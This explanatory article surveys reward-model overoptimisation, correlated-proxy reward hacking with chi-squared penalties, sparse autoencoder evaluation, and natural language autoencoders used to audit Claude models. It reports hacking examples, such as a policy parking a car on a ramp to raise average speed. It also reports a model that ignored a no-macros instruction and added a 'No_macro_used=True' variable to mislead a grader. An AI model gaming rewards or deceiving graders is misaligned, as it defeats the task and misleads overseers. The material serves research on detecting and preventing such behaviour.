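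KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and could also diverge further before overoptimising. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

### What raises or delays the peak

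Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't improve it.

A KL penalty did not help in the main reinforcement-learning setup. It made training settle at a smaller distance from the starting model, but the gold reward at any given distance was unchanged, so stopping early would have done as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh judgements. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, k rounds of retraining increase the final gold reward by b d log k. Each doubling of the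 number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

The original experiment yielded no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated it with newer models and proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%.

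The formula comes from a model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting model obeys

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Moving further from the starting model than roughly log(pM) nats therefore brings no benefit. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

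For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M itself explained 99.0%, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. It does rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, which explained only 57% and 80%. The theorem explains the ceiling but not the decline beyond it. Its proof assumes a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, which real proxies are not, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and left training policies to future work.

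A more accurate proxy can be worse for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others gave only a verdict. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But when the judges supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, that model reached a higher peak gold rating with the verdict-only judge in seven of eight matched settings.

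The gap averaged 126 Elo points across the eight settings, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three on the standard scale, but only five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. One of them peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

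Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference in results. But they found a similar reversal within a single training run, where a reasoning judge that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Choosing between these two judges by test accuracy would have led to the worse policy.

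The results are also evidence against always keeping a model close to its starting point. As the penalty for moving away weakened, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The strongest penalty had mostly prevented useful learning.

### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

In the experiments so far, the proxy is a learned model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed the more lenient definition of reward hacking described earlier, which also covers hand-written scores. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true objective under some familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, which serves as the reference policy. The proxy's correlation r with the true reward must be above zero over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, and hacking means ending up with less true reward than the reference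 policy earns.

In one simulation, a policy controls a few self-driving cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The true reward is a short average journey time, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. The optimised policy parks a car on the ramp permanently, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars behind the parked one are stuck. The average speed rises, but the journey times of the trapped cars grow without limit.

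Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under human driving contains hardly any information about it. That suggests penalising a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

Here P and Q are the *occupancy measures* of the new policy and the reference policy, meaning how often each one encounters every combination of situation and action. If the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

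true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy.

The proof puts both rewards on the same scale and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

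Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains 0.9 on the proxy with a chi-squared divergence of 1. The remainder can contribute at most 0.6 to this gain, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 and the divergence to 4, the remainder could contribute up to 1.2. This is more than the whole gain, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to have risen.

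Developers can train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The right penalty strength depends on r, which they don't know but could estimate by asking experts to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The bound can also be too conservative. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

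### Why a KL penalty lacks this guarantee

The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards showed that a model can get an enormous reward at almost no KL divergence. The two models in the theorem's example have KL divergences of only 0.15 and 0.002 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 10 million. KL divergence weights each output by the logarithm of how much more common it has become, while chi-squared divergence weights it by the ratio itself. An output that was nearly impossible before therefore adds a lot to the chi-squared divergence, even if the new model rarely produces it.

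The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, not the situations they end up in. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The policy sets insulin doses, the true reward reflects the patient's health risk, and the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the difference in actions, including KL and chi-squared penalties, cannot in general guarantee an improvement. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because no later situation depends on the answer.

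### Results in five simulations

Besides traffic and insulin, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three more settings. One was lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy ignores political costs. Another was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The last was a chatbot, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

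| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
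| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. The chi-squared penalty did best in the tomato simulation, where its policy outscored the one trained on the true reward. It recovered about 86% of the possible improvement in the insulin simulation, where the usual KL penalty recovered none, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. Much of its advantage for insulin seems to come from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy, which also compares both, scored −48.9 there, almost as good as chi-squared. The difference was small for the chatbot. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the median policy beat the reference in 52.8% of comparisons under chi-squared and 51.5% under KL, although one of the five KL runs collapsed to 12%.

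These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it required the true reward, which developers normally don't have. For insulin, only three of the seven chi-squared strengths beat the reference policy. The strongest penalty scored −113.3, well below the reference, although the theorem implies that an exact optimum at that strength would have been no worse than the reference. The likely cause is that a second neural network only estimates the divergence during training, because nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly in a simulation of this size.

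Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak and replace it with a tighter one. They calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. In the units used above, their bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

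In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to about 0.46. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This was expected because they optimised worst-case reward, but they also report higher average reward and lower variance over a wide range of correlations. Their method still needs a value for r, and it gives no guarantees for situations that the reference policy never reaches.

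### A gold reward model is still a model

When the gold reward comes from a trained model, the simulation measures divergence from that model rather than from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to human judgements, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Suppose the gold score equals real quality plus some error, and the proxy equals the gold score plus a further error. The simulation can detect only the second error. If both models score long answers too highly, for example, optimisation will make answers longer, both scores will rise, and the result will look like an improvement.

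The risk is greatest when the two models have a common origin. In the story experiment, the gold judge and all the proxies belonged to the Qwen3 family, and the gold judge gave only verdicts, like the proxies that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues therefore had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It preferred the verdict-only story in 42 pairs, no better than chance. They also found that in one setting 94% of the stories from the peak of verdict-only training began with the same line. A reader who wanted variety would not share the gold judge's high rating of these stories.

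A gold model can also become unreliable under optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack their "true" reward model too, so they did not train a chatbot on it. When a gold score falls late in training, part of the fall may be the gold model's own error on text unlike its training data. The gold judge in the story experiment agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable on the strange stories that heavy optimisation produces.

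Simulators of physical tasks avoid this problem because a program can calculate journey times or glucose levels directly. However, Laidlaw and colleagues took three of their environments from earlier work on reward hacking and adjusted the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. Their results are good evidence about remedies, but not about how often ordinary proxies fail.

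A gold score that is a single number can miss a failure, even if it is exact. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on visual reward models and measured the outcomes from the simulator's state. As training went on, the robots completed their task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. Checking only for a fall in the gold score would have missed this increase.

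## Sparse autoencoders tested against known features and random controls

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for reading a network's internals. It breaks an activation down into a few active units, called *latents*, and rebuilds the activation from them. Developers train it to rebuild activations accurately, but they want each latent to correspond to something the network represents.

Researchers can plant known features in artificial activations and test whether an SAE finds them. They can also compare a trained SAE with a *random control*, an SAE in which part is random instead of learned, or test whether latents help with a practical task.

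These tests bear on three claims that people often confuse. The first is that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that the other standard metrics don't show it either, which is true of most of them. The third and broadest is that SAEs are useless, which even the researchers who reported the best-known negative results reject.

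### What an SAE computes

SAEs rest on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few concepts at a time. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation for the word "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE should recover these directions from unlabelled activations.

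It processes an activation x in three steps:

1. An *encoder* computes one weighted sum of the numbers in x for each latent.
2. A threshold function σ sets most of these sums to zero. The latents that remain above zero are active.
3. A *decoder* multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results.

In symbols, with z for the latents' values and x̂ for the reconstruction,

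z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. The two b terms are learned constants. Each activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs for this model 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of values in an activation.

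The standard loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. Some newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps k per input on average. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries of general concepts inside larger, more detailed ones.

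The average number of active latents per input is called *L0*. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. They may also put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) still relied on these measures to evaluate a new set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The measures don't always change together. Raising L0 hardly changed the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by those SAEs, but it generally improved the model's predictions.

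The true objective is for latents to correspond to what the network represents and to help people do safety work, such as recognising harmful requests or finding out why a model misbehaves. An SAE could achieve the first part without the second if the concepts it finds are real but not useful for the task.

### How a wrong dictionary wins

A small example shows how the wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one. Let f1 and f2 be two features represented by orthogonal unit vectors. Half of the inputs are f1 alone, and the other half are f1 + f2. The SAE has no bias terms and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The table gives the squared error for a dictionary with the true features and for one that replaces f2 with a mixture of f1 and f2.

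| Input | True dictionary: f1 and f2 | Mixed dictionary: f1 and (f1 + f2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 + f2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 0 |

The true dictionary can reconstruct only one of the two features in f1 + f2. The mixed dictionary has a latent for the combination and reconstructs everything perfectly. Anyone who compares the two by reconstruction error will choose the mixed dictionary, although none of its latents represents f2 alone.

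Suppose f1 means "mammal" and f2 means "pig". The mixed latent is active for every pig and for nothing else, so it works well as a pig detector on these inputs. The other latent looks like a mammal detector but misses every pig. Switching off the mixed latent to remove "pig" from an activation also removes "mammal".

If two latents can be active, the true dictionary also has an error of 0, but it uses 1.5 latents on average while the mixed dictionary uses 1. A penalty on active latents therefore still favours the mixed dictionary. Researchers call this problem *feature absorption*. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other latents have absorbed the feature there.

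Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that training produces mixed dictionaries when L0 is too low. They generated artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 present at a time and random correlations between them. They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with a ground-truth SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE. At every L0 below the true value, researchers relying on the usual plot would have rejected the correct SAE.

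The trained SAE achieved its lower error by mixing correlated features. Each feature's latent picks up a bit of the features that often occur with it and a negative amount of those that rarely do, so a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. In a smaller test with five features, the researchers started training at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and this small shortfall was enough to make training move away from the correct dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so some small change to it will reduce that error.

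With L0 set to the true value of 11, the SAE learned all the features correctly, so reconstruction error was a good training signal once the sparsity setting was right. Setting L0 too high also led to mixing, but many latents remained correct. An SAE recovered when its L0 started too high and came down to 11, but it did not fully recover when its L0 started too low and went up.

In a real model the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the latents' directions overlap, because latents that mix features share components. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where latents were best at identifying labelled concepts. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is better at ruling out values of L0 that are too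 low than at finding the best one, since in some layers it stays nearly flat over a wide range of values.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Setting L0 correctly isn't always enough for an SAE to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 present at a time. Having far more features than dimensions is closer to what the superposition hypothesis implies for language models. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and looked for latents whose directions closely matched the true features.

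When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so they were recoverable.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one input in 16 and others in only three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain a lot of variance while missing most of the features. This is worrying for safety work, where the features people most want to find may be rare.

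The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with more structured correlations. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32. The four designs still ranked in the same order by variance explained as by this similarity. Reconstruction can thus help compare SAEs even when a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

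The ranking is less reliable in real language models. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction but did best on several metrics for detecting concepts and separating them. One of these tests starts with a classifier that should predict people's professions but also relies on gender. Researchers switch off a few latents related to gender and measure how much the profession predictions improve.

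As the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved for every design, but feature absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also became worse at removing unwanted correlations. This looks like reconstruction diverging from the true objective, although the other metrics are proxies too. Very poor reconstruction was still a warning sign, since the original ReLU design reconstructed worst and did worse than the other designs on five of the eight metrics.

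As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, which could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

### Random controls

Since reconstruction isn't enough, researchers also use metrics that seem closer to the true objective. Korznikov and colleagues tested three of them:

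- *Automated interpretability.* A language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Another copy then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Guessing would score 0.5.
- *Sparse probing.* A simple classifier tries to detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent. Guessing again scores 0.5.
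- *Causal editing.* Researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and at leaving other facts alone.

If these metrics detect learned features, a trained SAE should easily beat one whose features are random. Korznikov and colleagues built three controls. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the rest. The second also trains the directions, but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

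In the headline comparison, the best control for each metric scores 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed.

| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
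| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The clearest failure is in probing, where an SAE with completely random directions kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

The result for causal editing is weaker because it depends on the control whose directions stay near their random start, and that control can still learn a lot. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction allows a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Every latent could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31,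 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Truly random directions scored 0.554, well below the trained SAE.

Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of causal editing. In two of the three layers, though, every editing score lay between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly distinguish any of the SAEs. The metrics contain some information about learning, but a good score proves little without a control. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

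A non-random dictionary can also show that SAE training adds little to a probing score. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes one directly from a language model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into scores for possible next words. On Gemma 3-4B, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, and it matched the SAE when the classifier could use 50 units. The dictionary contains learned information because the matrix is part of the trained model, but it requires no SAE training.

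### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can also randomise the network and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and scored a sample of latents for interpretability. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a high score can't by itself show that an SAE has found learned concepts.

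The latents for random networks may still represent something real. A random network mostly passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's word representations with random noise, drawn afresh each time a word occurred, and interpretability scores fell to near chance.

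Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and found a difference between trained and random networks that the average interpretability score did not show. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks remained tied to one or a few words. This is a rough measure of abstractness, since a latent active on many unrelated words would also score highly.

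### Measures that pass the test

The strongest response to the random-control results comes from image models, where people have already labelled many concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with traits such as "striped belly" and of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. Their *MATCHScore* measures how closely the on-off pattern of a few latents matches the human labels.

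Agreement could be coincidental, for example if a certain background often appears with a certain bird. To test for this, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. If a belly changes from solid to striped, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The *TAPAScore* is the average change in the latents that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off. A perfect response would score 2, and no response would score 0.

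Both scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Three existing metrics were worse at separating these conditions. One hardly distinguished them, another failed on the bird images but not on the everyday scenes, and the third scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. So the claim that SAE metrics are insufficient doesn't apply to every possible metric.

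The two new scores also disagreed for TopK SAEs on the bird images. As the dictionary grew, agreement with the labels mostly rose, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Larger dictionaries contained more latents that happened to fit the labels but didn't respond to the property itself.

These results don't fully answer Korznikov and colleagues. Klotz and colleagues tested an entirely untrained SAE, but not one with a random decoder and a trained encoder, which is a harder control to beat. Their method also needs human labels, so it can only check concepts people have already thought of, and a network may use different ones. For language models, making two texts that differ in exactly one concept may be harder than changing one concept in a picture.

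### Results on safety tasks

Researchers can test whether an SAE helps with a downstream task without knowing which features are real. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test, in which they tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation.

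The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request). They then tested the classifiers on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

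The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data. One using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The most direct evidence about reconstruction was that a linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered for recognising harm, as Tool P did in the earlier example of two reconstructions with equal scores. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed a concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept.

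SAEs have also done poorly in other comparisons with simple methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives could match SAEs at spotting accidental correlations and poor-quality data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that classifiers based on SAEs did not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions, such as when data was scarce. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

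The problem also occurs outside language models. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAE dictionaries for steering an astronomical image model. All 15 beat a random direction of the same size, but 13 lost to the difference between two groups' average activations. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would do well. Beating a random direction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary would be useful in practice.

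There is nevertheless evidence that SAE latents affect a model's behaviour. He et al. used them to push Qwen3 models towards refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that refuses everything isn't safer in any useful sense, so the experiment doesn't show that the latents can improve safety.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and moved most of their effort elsewhere. They based this on several failed applications and known defects such as feature absorption, and said the harmful-intent results alone would not have been enough. They did not consider SAEs useless, and recommended that future work pay less attention to the plot of sparsity against reconstruction.

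### SAEs as tools for discovery

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not how good the SAEs were. Even a perfect SAE, Marks argued, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

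The objection has some force, because a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept it needs to detect, while an SAE is trained without labels. A commenter in the same discussion as Marks added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case a latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would seem faulty. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. Neither point explains why a probe on the reconstruction did worse than one on the original activation, so the finding that the SAEs lost relevant information still stands.

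SAEs are trained without labels, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues used SAEs and found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. A classifier could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm, so the researchers removed these differences before the main comparison. They thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

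Marks sees more value in using sparse autoencoders to correct a model when the right labelled data don't exist. For the profession classifier, a person can read the descriptions of its latents and switch off those related to gender, without any examples labelled by gender. This evidence is weaker than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words also works well. Marks still expects the approach to help with harder problems, such as separating what a model represents as true from what it predicts a person wants to hear.

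When SAEs are used for discovery, a mixed or partly wrong latent does limited damage as long as someone checks the idea it suggests by other means. Missing features are a bigger problem. The SAEs in the artificial tests missed most of the rare features while explaining 71% of the variance, so failing to find a latent for deception would be little evidence that a model doesn't represent deception.

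## Text explanations of a model's activations, followed through training

SAE latents are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what each one means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary English. Like an SAE, it learns by reconstructing the activation, and its developers track its training with the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

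Researchers have scored the explanations at many points during training. They tend to contain more useful information as FVE rises, at least early on. The share of false claims does not fall, and it rose in experiments on smaller models.

### How an NLA learns

An NLA consists of two language models, which researchers make from copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a short explanation. The *reconstructor* reads only this explanation and produces a list of numbers, which should match the original activation. Training has two stages:

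1. *Supervised start.* Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
2. *Reinforcement learning.* The verbaliser writes explanations of new activations and earns more reward the smaller the reconstruction's squared error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same explanations. FVE rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Anthropic evaluated.

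The reward doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy the text that produced the activation. The supervised start and a KL penalty keep the explanations close to normal English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text degenerated into gibberish while FVE increased.

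The researchers also looked for a hidden code in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on the meaning of the words rather than their exact form. This is weak evidence that the explanations are true, because a false statement stays false when it is paraphrased or translated.

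### Use in auditing Claude

Anthropic uses NLAs to look for things that a model represents but doesn't write down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

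In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Auditors have continued to use the method on later models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions that researchers used it during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find similar reasoning about graders.

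Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes, treating what they suggest as hypotheses, and checking these by other methods.

### More information, but also more false claims

A *confabulation* is a claim in an explanation that its source contradicts or does not support. Confabulations are easiest to check when they are about the text the model was reading. In Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models, scores on tests with known answers improved during training, though sometimes only a little, as on one test for Opus 4.6 where the score rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat, and the writing quality of the explanations steadily declined.

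Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Apertus. They scored the explanations with three separate judges. All three were the same language model, but each saw different material:

- The utility judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text, how it continued, and whether the model would answer or refuse.
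- The source-support judge saw the explanation and the text, and checked each claim against the text.
- The writing judge saw only the explanation and counted unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

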